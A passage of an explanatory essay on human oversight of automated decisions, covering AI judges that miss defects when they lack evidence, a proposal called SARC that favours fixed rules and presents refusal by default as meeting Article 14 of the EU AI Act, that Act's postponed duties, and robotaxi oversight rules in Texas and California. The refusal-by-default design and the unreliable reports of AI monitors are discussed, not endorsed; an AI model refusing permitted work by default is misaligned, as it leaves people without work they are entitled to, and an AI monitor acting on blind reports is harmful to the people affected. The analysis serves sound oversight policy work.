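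A second model may also lack the necessary facts. If it reads the same bank record as the first, it can't verify that the pensioner's new landlord exists. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that AI judges miss defects when they can't see the evidence. If software then acts automatically on their unreliable reports, the result can be worse than doing nothing.

For checks on agents' actions, *SARC* recommends fixed rules over a second language model, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. Fixed rules work well for a spending limit, but they cannot settle an ambiguous payment. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found two models unsuitable for screening research manuscripts but possibly useful for writing comments that a person oversees. An AI reviewer could similarly collect documents, group related cases and flag anything odd about a payment, while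 an analyst makes the decision. This would save less time than letting the AI decide, but the AI's blind spots would do less harm as long as the analyst looks beyond its summary.

### What the law requires

*SARC* presents refusal by default as part of meeting Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but this is an interpretation. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and that they can disregard, override or reverse its output. It does not limit the number of cases per reviewer or require a test in which many systems ask for review at once. It also does not specify whether oversight is still effective if cases wait 23 hours, though a court might decide that it is not.

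Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This makes mistakes less likely but doubles the review work for each match, and the article makes no provision for days when there are many more matches than usual.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products. The Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the invented bank's model would probably not be high-risk.

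Texas adopted new rules for robotaxis after some blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) lists licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. None of these is by itself a limit on remote staff's workload or a test under simultaneous demand, although a regulator could ask for both in a response plan.

California's rule that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds is more concrete. Companies choose how to staff for this, so they have good reason to keep the people who answer the hotline separate from those who help the cars. But the rule covers only telephone calls, and does not limit how many cars one assistant may serve or how long a car may wait for an answer.

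Meeting the 30-second limit on an ordinary day is also weak evidence that a company would meet it in an emergency. During the blackout, requests from Waymo's cars slowed the company's answers to hotline calls. A regulator could test for this by having city staff call the hotline repeatedly while the company replays the requests its cars sent that evening.
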